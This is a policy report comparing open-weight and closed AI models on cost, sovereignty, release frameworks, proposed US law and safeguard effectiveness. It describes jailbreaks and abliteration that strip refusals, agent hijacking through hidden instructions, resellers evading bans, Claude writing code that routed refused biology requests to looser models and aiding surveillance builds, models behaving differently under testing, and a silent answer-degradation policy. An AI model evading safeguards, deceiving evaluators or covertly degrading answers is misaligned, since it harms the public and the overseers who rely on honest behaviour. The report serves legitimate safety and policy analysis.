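Once a developer publishes weights, any company with servers can sell access to the same model. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, explains that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Closed developers then have to respond. Mozilla found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell in three years from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens, the small units of text that models process (Business Standard, 2026). It credits much of the fall to open models, especially Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's. But Mozilla campaigns for open source, and better chips and methods would have lowered prices anyway, so the size of open models' effect is uncertain.

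Publishing a model's weights also limits what its developer can charge later. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, but a customer who objected could run the published weights on another company's servers, whereas a customer of a closed model would have to change models. Amodei accepts this part of the letter, at least for some uses.

Customers can still be locked in to a supplier when a model's weights are open, however. Krikorian thinks lock-in is moving to the harness, the software around a model that determines what the model can look up, remember and do. He compares this to farmers who owned their tractors while the manufacturer controlled the software. A company that has stored years of working records in one supplier's harness may find it hard to leave, even if it could replace the model in an afternoon. He advises developers to keep those records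 in portable formats and have a second model ready for use.

Running an open model takes work too. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure. Krikorian estimates that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 percent of the revenue. Part of that gap is the saving that competition is supposed to bring, and part is what large companies pay for support and the best performance, which they may keep paying for.

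Open weights do little to reduce concentration in cloud computing and chips. Chatham House notes that customers of AI services indirectly pay an even smaller set of cloud companies for computing power. Those companies buy many of their chips from Nvidia.

### Self-determination

A customer can get a low price and still have no say in the provider's policies. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers protested. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to make that decision.

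Kostanyan describes the difference as one between renting and owning. Mozilla similarly argues in Fortune (2026) that open-source AI lets governments and companies own the infrastructure they build on. Its report gives examples of groups building or using AI without needing a company's permission. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

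For some people, owning the AI model they use is a matter of physical safety. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests and her government may demand them. A model on her own laptop sends nothing to the company or the government. But Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. The strongest open models need a server, so most activists would have to trust whoever owns it. His argument supports good small models more directly than open-weight frontier models.

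Countries face a similar limit. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it, while a subscriber could lose access. But the government still depends on someone else for the next model. The Manhattan Institute observes that American companies release open models voluntarily and irregularly, so developers cannot plan around them. The Chinese alternatives come from firms subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. A country that wanted full independence would also need chips, electricity and people able to train a model.

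### Justice

In a 2024 essay, Chatham House calls the concentration of power "a fundamental AI risk" that only decentralising and democratising access can mitigate. It argues that the safety debate focuses on misuse and faulty output and largely ignores the danger that a few firms will monopolise the benefits. On this view, concentrated control is a harm even if no model is breached and prices are low. If so, keeping a model's weights secret is not automatically the cautious choice, because it may reduce misuse but adds to the concentration of power.

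Most of the essay's examples concern who supplies the material for AI and who profits. The essay argues that large AI firms have treated the world's languages as raw resources to extract and enclose in proprietary systems. Its counterexample is BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that works in 46 languages and was built jointly by more than 1,000 researchers. Gladstein adds that closed services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

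Open weights remove the card requirement, but users still need hardware, electricity and skilled staff. They are likely to help universities, mid-sized companies and middle-income countries before they help the poorest, and their overall effect on inequality needs to be measured. They can also shift control from one small group of developers to another. A week before the letter, China's president, Xi Jinping, promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Asia to prevent "new historical injustices" in access to AI, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Countries that accepted the offer might come to rely on a few Chinese developers.

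Chatham House also described most fears about AI as uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated. That was easier to believe in 2024 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. If some capabilities are dangerous, decentralising them spreads the power to do harm along with the benefits, and we cannot decide how far to decentralise from the justice argument alone.

Konwinski shares the fear of concentration but does not want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons, an institution in which scientists from many universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and industry would fund it. Chatham House also wants public money for research institutions and supercomputing centres. A commons could let more people study and shape frontier AI without putting every model's weights on the internet, though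 Konwinski concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest private labs.

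## Proposals to release models according to tested risk

Some researchers want developers to decide whether to release each frontier model based on what tests show it can do, rather than releasing all of them or keeping all of them closed. Developers would decide separately about the weights, the training data and the other parts of a system.

### Opening some components and not others

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, each of which a developer can open to a different degree: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. They value openness only as a means to safety, innovation, democratic control and national security, and argue that opening a component may advance one of these goals while setting back another.

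Investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training dataset. They could examine it because it was open, but developers had already trained popular image generators on it.

Treating the components separately also gives regulators more options. A regulator worried about hidden defects could require a developer to disclose its test records without requiring it to publish the weights. That would help an outside auditor, but not a government that wants to own the model it runs.

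Nobel and colleagues warn that lawmakers who see only "open" and "closed" models are more likely to consider banning open ones. Governments have restricted narrow kinds of software, such as strong encryption, but have never come close to outlawing open-source software as a whole. Some AI bills have gone further. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have made developers certify that they could monitor and control their models after release. Developers can't do that once the weights are public, so the bill would have ruled out open release for the models it covered, even though it didn't mention open release.

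The article ends with a research agenda rather than rules, so a developer with a finished model still needs a way to decide whether to publish the weights.

### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that before releasing a model, developers show that doing so is safe. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. UK Biobank already shares medical data this way, vetting applicants and holding them to security standards. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. If no level of access were safe, the developer would not release the model at all. Özcan and colleagues accept that this might leave most of the world without the strongest models.

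Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a model to the evidence for them.

Companies currently set their own risk thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and applied safeguards to it. The same year, DeepSeek made an updated R1 free to download, and it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the scores do not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, and there was no common standard for determining whether it was.

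Vetted downloads can leak, as Llama's weights did in 2023, and one leak turns a restricted release into an open one.

### The framework of November 2026

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed procedure for open-weight models near the frontier. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.ai, a company that publishes such models. The procedure has six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

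A developer first identifies what could go wrong. Someone may remove the safeguards and share the altered model, or a customer may accidentally weaken them while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that a model escapes human control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely than selling access does.

The developer then sets thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks an early warning. Where they fall for a given release depends on four factors:

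- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and under what oversight
- the threat sources, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and skill as the developer
- the enabling capability, meaning what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand an attack and recover

A release crosses a threshold when the danger from environment, threats and capability exceeds what society can absorb. No formula exists for this, and Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement. They advise treating the same capability as more dangerous in an open release, because a closed developer can reduce some of the risk with filters and account bans. Society's resilience is harder to factor in because published weights reach every country at once, so the relevant level is arguably that of the least prepared country.

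In the analysis stage, the developer modifies its own model as an attacker might, because testing the model as released shows only the minimum it could do in the wrong hands. Testers fine-tune it for harmful tasks, edit its weights and then measure what it can do. They also compare it with existing tools and closed models to estimate its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and a third-party audit, while simpler checks are enough for one well below them. The developer should test again whenever it makes a material change, such as giving the model new tools.

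The evaluation stage sorts models into zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for altered versions, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first or offering the model only through an API while it decides. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after publication, other people have to limit the damage.

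Most mitigation therefore has to happen before release, and Tse and colleagues particularly emphasize filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Governance, the last stage, extends to hosting companies, download sites and firms that adapt the model, because the developer's internal controls do not cover them. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model and uses it to cause harm.

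### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel.

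Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. But its hacking ability improved more than the company expected, according to the model card quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and the gains were largest in the later steps of an attack. On ExploitGym, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, the model scored 105 with a two-hour limit, up from 29 for the previous model.

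Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the company said it spent the two weeks before release on safety evaluations and hardening. A custom licence requires some large companies to pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. This gives Z.ai some influence over big hosting firms but none over a criminal who downloads the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

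The delay reduced the danger only if something improved in the meantime. Partners may have found and fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, and two weeks is enough for some of that work. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the partners had finished testing, and it published on schedule. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai released the weights only after the evaluations were complete. Both accounts can be true, but because Z.ai set the date in advance, it is hard to tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

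The rule about the closed frontier is also hard to apply to GLM-5.3. Its CyberGym score was slightly above those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would need a third-party audit, but it trailed both at exploiting flaws. IlSoftware.it cautions that the scores come from Z.ai and are not an independent certification, and Z.ai also chose the security partners.

The open-ended delay of GLM-5.4's weights leaves more room for test results to decide the matter.

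### Two designs for American law

Z.ai's delay was voluntary. Anthropic wants Congress to make testing compulsory for large developers. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators.

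By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. No other federal agency could halt the model.

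These grounds are narrower than those in Anthropic's June framework. The framework referred to "foreseeable and material" risk, which is easier to prove than imminent risk, and also listed automated AI research as a danger. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that criminals used for fraud. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that no AI incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused damage on the scale of the threshold.

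Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspected that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker in emergency powers than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the summer. He thought limiting those powers might make sense if one didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic has reason to worry about unfair use, since the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

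Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a later post on the same blog. Cimino said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the section on state law. He wrote that the aim was to let a court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

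That test, like Amodei's November proposals, would be harder for open-weight developers to meet. A suspension order would have little effect unless it came before they published their weights.

The Manhattan Institute wants more American open-weight models because developers around the world now build mainly on Chinese ones. Hugging Face hosts more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and Chinese developers usually offer freer licences than American developers do. Leading American labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

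Competitors that coordinate risk breaking antitrust law, so those labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that any lab using it publishes capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

Anthropic's bill would apply to every large developer and could stop a release but never require one. The Manhattan Institute's plan would push labs to publish models in return for protection. Labs could decline, so the plan's success depends on how much they value that protection. The released models would also have to be better than Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of models meeting all these conditions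 may be narrow.

### One model under five schemes

Suppose a large American developer wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained. In biology, the model adds little to existing tools, even after testers have removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it for harmful tasks. But it fails the test in hacking, because it can break into well-defended systems that no public model can.

A developer cannot release a model's biology capabilities and withhold its hacking capabilities, because the same weights produce both. Tse and colleagues report early work on training selected capabilities into separate modules that a developer could withhold, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. For now, developers have to base the release decision for the whole model on its highest-risk test result.

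| Scheme | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Nobel and colleagues' components | Keep the weights closed and open other parts, such as test records; no fixed rule |
| Özcan and colleagues' tiers | Let vetted researchers download the model if its scientific value is clear, and offer others a sandbox |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Restrict or stage the release if the model has crossed a yellow line; suspend it if the model has crossed a red line |
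| Anthropic's draft bill | Publish, unless Commerce persuades a judge that the risk is imminent and large enough |
| Manhattan Institute's trade | Keep this model closed and find another that passes in time for the next scheduled release |

Under these tiers, a biologist with good credentials and a good reason to download the model would also receive a powerful hacking tool, so a sandbox may be better even for vetted scientists.

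The answer also depends on when the model is assessed. If a rival published a model equally good at hacking a month later, the marginal risk of the first model would shrink, and the framework might then allow its full release. If developers kept applying this reasoning, the danger could grow without limit, because each model adds only a little to the one before. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases add up and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

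### What tests can establish

All of these schemes need tests that find the dangers. The machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Krueger and adds an example from the same month, when Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The company released the model anyway, as a closed service that it could still monitor and withdraw. An open-weight developer with the same result could not monitor or withdraw its model after release.

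Test results can also be hard to act on. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers measured how much the larger one could help a biological attacker. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other open models did about as well. The researchers concluded that release could add some biological capability, and OpenAI released the models. That decision may be easier to defend on the basis of marginal risk than on the absolute level of danger.

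Zhang thinks part of the problem is that testers rarely specify which attacker they have in mind. A model that is useless to a lone amateur may be very useful to a funded team with a year to work. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial plan before they see the results. This would make results easier to compare, but it would not reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

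Krueger's point weakens the case for using tests to approve releases more than the case for using them to stop releases. Under Anthropic's bill, a developer may publish until someone shows a serious danger, which is what tests are best at finding. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety first, which may be impossible with current tests. Their approach is more cautious, but if regulators applied it strictly, it could keep every frontier model closed.

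### Small developers and incumbents

The largest companies can most easily afford testing. Forkast, a news site, observed in July that only a few firms can pay for the safety infrastructure that Amodei considers necessary.

The drafters of both federal bills have tried to limit the burden. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most startups and universities. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three levels of requirements in the FRONTIER Act. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to report on its models and any incidents. Larger developers would also need an annual audit, and the top five or so companies would need continuous outside assessment.

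However, if training becomes cheap enough, a small company could publish a dangerous model while remaining exempt under Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and spending. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would cover these companies, but small developers would again face the cost of testing unless someone else paid. Anthropic's framework mentions government money and a common industry fund for evaluators. A common fund would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Under the draft bill, those companies could pay evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

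### Developers abroad

An American judge can order Anthropic to suspend a model but has little power over Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai. Strict national rules might therefore hold back American open-weight models while Chinese ones could still be downloaded. Özcan and colleagues want national safety institutes to agree on common tests, though they admit that the institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for example, has focused more on particular applications of AI than on frontier models.

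Some pressure to test also comes from within China. A national standards committee has called on model providers and open-source communities to write shared safety rules and specify prohibited uses. Z.ai took part in the November framework, which shows that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts the principle of withholding a dangerous model. But the framework is not binding, and Moonshot, whose models lead the open-weight rankings, did not help write it.

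The Manhattan Institute would respond to Chinese models by offering better American ones. That might make businesses and governments less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but it would not stop an attacker from using a Chinese model. Anthropic's framework addresses that problem with measures that work wherever a model comes from, such as disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and hardened infrastructure. Anthropic warns that these take years to build and cannot be improvised in a crisis.

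## Whether proprietary developers' safeguards work better

Testing can keep a dangerous model from being released. After release, a developer has to rely on other safeguards, and one that publishes the model's weights gives up control of most of them.

| Safeguard | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Stays in the weights until someone removes it |
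| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate programs check each request and each answer | Work only where whoever runs the model installs them |
| Usage monitoring | The host looks for signs of abuse across many requests | The developer sees nothing; a hosting company can watch its own customers |
| Account bans | The host shuts out an abusive customer | A private copy needs no account |
| Identity checks | The developer vets customers before giving them access | Anyone can get a copy unvetted |
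| Later fixes | The developer corrects the model for every customer at once | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies remain |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops running the model | Existing copies keep working |

Refusal training survives release because it is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can tamper with it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can at best make removing them more laborious. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, meaning one altered to suppress its refusals.

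An attacker who removes a model's refusals loses little of its capability. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers used abliteration, a technique for suppressing refusals, on GLM-5.3. The altered model refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks.

A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out, and a criminal would have no reason to include them. Filters are still useful to organisations that want them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school could run it alongside Kimi K3 to protect its pupils.

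*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users and control their access.

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The rise could mean more abuse, better detection, or more customers opening new accounts after a ban. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from countries it does not serve, so the count is a poor measure of how much harm the bans prevent.

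Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show why it matters whether a developer can fix or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

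A closed developer therefore has more tools. Whether its models are harder to misuse depends on how well it uses them.

### What the refusal tests measured

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared how readily open and closed models help with harmful requests by trying publicly known jailbreaks on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100 percent of tests, and the American models complied in 5 to 12 percent. The American group included gpt-oss, whose weights are public, so openness alone probably does not explain the gap. DeepSeek had also done less to train its models to refuse.

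A year later another Chinese developer did better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers without adding filters, as many users of an open-weight model would. They used the American models, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, through online services with the same filters the public encounters.

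In one test, CAISI made 30 requests for help with hacking. It stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each, because many hacking tasks are also legitimate security work. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

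In another test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench that involved building working attacks on V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model worked as an agent, using tools over up to 300 turns, and refused none of the tasks.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether a model answered and how fully, but not whether it was right. A wrong answer would count against the model as much as a correct one, so the result measures willingness to answer rather than how much help an attacker would get.

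SaferAI, a non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the tasks, which covered offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could lead to a medicine or a weapon). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, while SaferAI found that it refused nothing. Both can be right because they tested different tasks. In CAISI's 30 requests, the user stated a malicious purpose in a single message. SaferAI gave the model offensive work, which is closer to CAISI's ten exploit tasks, where CAISI also found no refusals. GLM-5.2 seems to respond more to the intent users state than to the harm the work could do.

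The exploit tasks are the better guide to hacking risk, since a criminal has no reason to tell the model that a request is for a crime. But a model that refused all exploit work would also refuse the bank's engineer described earlier, whose request is identical to the thief's. Telling the two apart requires identity checks, which the developer cannot carry out once the weights are public.

The biology results are harder to reconcile, because CAISI found some refusals and SaferAI found none. CAISI chose questions for their sensitivity, while SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have looked more like ordinary research, which models tend to help with.

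Both comparisons also mix the effects of training with the effects of filters. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 without added protections to American models with all their protections on. That is a fair comparison of what users get, but it does not show how much of the difference would remain if Anthropic or OpenAI published their weights.

CAISI's capability tests used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off and the trained refusals intact. Both got further than GLM-5.2 in building exploits, so their refusal training did not stop them. Much of the protection against these models being used for hacking therefore seems to come from filters, which would be lost if the weights were released.

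*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit tasks or a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The American models had their filters off, so the results do not show which models refuse more.

Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro either. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but these refusals did not delay the testing for long.

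Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, brought no visible improvement in safeguards. The model refused none of the offensive tasks when the security research firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

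Fasano and colleagues published their results through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison. But Irregular's finding and the government tests of the previous model support their results. The published model was still easy to misuse despite Z.ai's two-week delay.

### The biology cases that Anthropic detected

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support developing biological weapons. The cases appear in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also covers hacking, fraud and surveillance between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and did not assert that the scientists intended harm.

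The first case began in May, when someone asked for help with a grant application and a filter blocked every exchange about it. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Such research can contribute to vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

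Anthropic found a reselling platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in places where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told governments and the other AI companies affected.

The operator was back within days. The platform then sent more permissive models biology requests that Claude would have refused, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

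Another researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical.

The filters did not always push people towards weak models. A customer of a different reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the application focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

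In the last two cases, researchers were designing or altering toxins, and the filter rarely blocked them. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, but these researchers were working on new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep the toxins' identity vague in progress reports.

These cases are good evidence that a closed developer can detect worrying use. If the same scientists had run GLM-5.2 on a university server, Z.ai would have had nothing to investigate or report to a government. The cases are much weaker evidence that a closed developer can keep determined people out. Anthropic's filters did block the most dangerous requests they were built for, but the operator it banned returned, and refused requests went to models with fewer restrictions. A filter on one company's model protects the public less when another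 model will do the same work.

Anthropic also cannot see everything its customers do with Claude. Some customers have agreements that Anthropic will not keep their data, and scientists on the reselling platform continued to reach Claude through them. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires data retention and checks on users and their institutions. Those measures would also reduce privacy for honest users, including dissidents who fear surveillance.

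Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it missed. Anthropic chose the cases, describes them as notable rather than typical, and did not take them as evidence of an imminent biological threat. Its review of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Monitoring can also catch abuse that a filter would miss. A China-based app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where these personas talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic found it by looking at the operation as a whole.

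Banning a customer has no effect on what they have already built. One subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to write a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the programming work, but the finished platform kept running because it used local models.

### How much closed developers differ

A developer that controls access to its model can filter and monitor its use and patch flaws, but it won't necessarily do these things well. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. Both companies can correct their models for every user, which Z.ai and Moonshot cannot do, but customers and the public get little benefit from this ability until the companies use it.

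Opus 4.7's refusals in SaferAI's test are therefore evidence about Anthropic's safeguards, not about closed models in general. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would learn more from tests of the particular model than from knowing who holds its weights.

Safeguards also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic gave its 2025 models lighter biological safeguards because tests showed the models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It was no longer sure of this for its newer models, so it launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology. The older models stayed on sale, and the bird flu researcher used them.

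Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's disclosure, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but misusers had less time to try Fable 5. It went on general sale only in June, about two-thirds of the way through the period the disclosure covers, and Anthropic suspended it for part of that month.

Some of Claude's failures resemble those of GLM-5.2, in that both models were better at recognising a harmful purpose than a harmful task. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies used 16 Claude accounts to help build surveillance systems. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but carried out many of the programming tasks behind the surveillance, including work on a browser extension that harvested people's identities. In one of three linked cases involving Chinese security bodies, Claude complied over many sessions without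 any safeguard intervening. The difference from GLM-5.2 was that Anthropic could later find and ban these accounts and use the cases to train its next models.

Anthropic's controls have also failed to protect Claude. The company accuses seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission since its first disclosure in February. The largest campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic warns that a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. If so, weak account checks at a closed developer can make open-weight models more dangerous.

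Outside oversight is also patchy. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework covers reviews of certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but reportedly not open ones so far. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Mindgard alerted Moonshot after bypassing the safeguards of an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, but had not heard back, according to CBS News.

For an ordinary user, an open-weight model from a careful hosting company may be safer than a closed model with poor safeguards. But the host's safeguards do less to stop an abuser, who can run the same model elsewhere, whereas someone banned from Claude has to return under another identity or settle for a different model.

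### Protection inside the weights

Some trained-in protections last after release because the people who run the model want them. One example is resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. A company that uses an open-weight model to sort its email has good reason to keep this protection. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system developed new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

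Safeguards are much harder to build against someone who holds the model's weights. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, so anyone who removes the refusals can get that knowledge. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place.

The best-developed method is to filter dangerous material, such as technical documents relevant to biological weapons, out of the training data before training begins. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from trillions of words and word fragments, and it is difficult to remove that knowledge afterwards.

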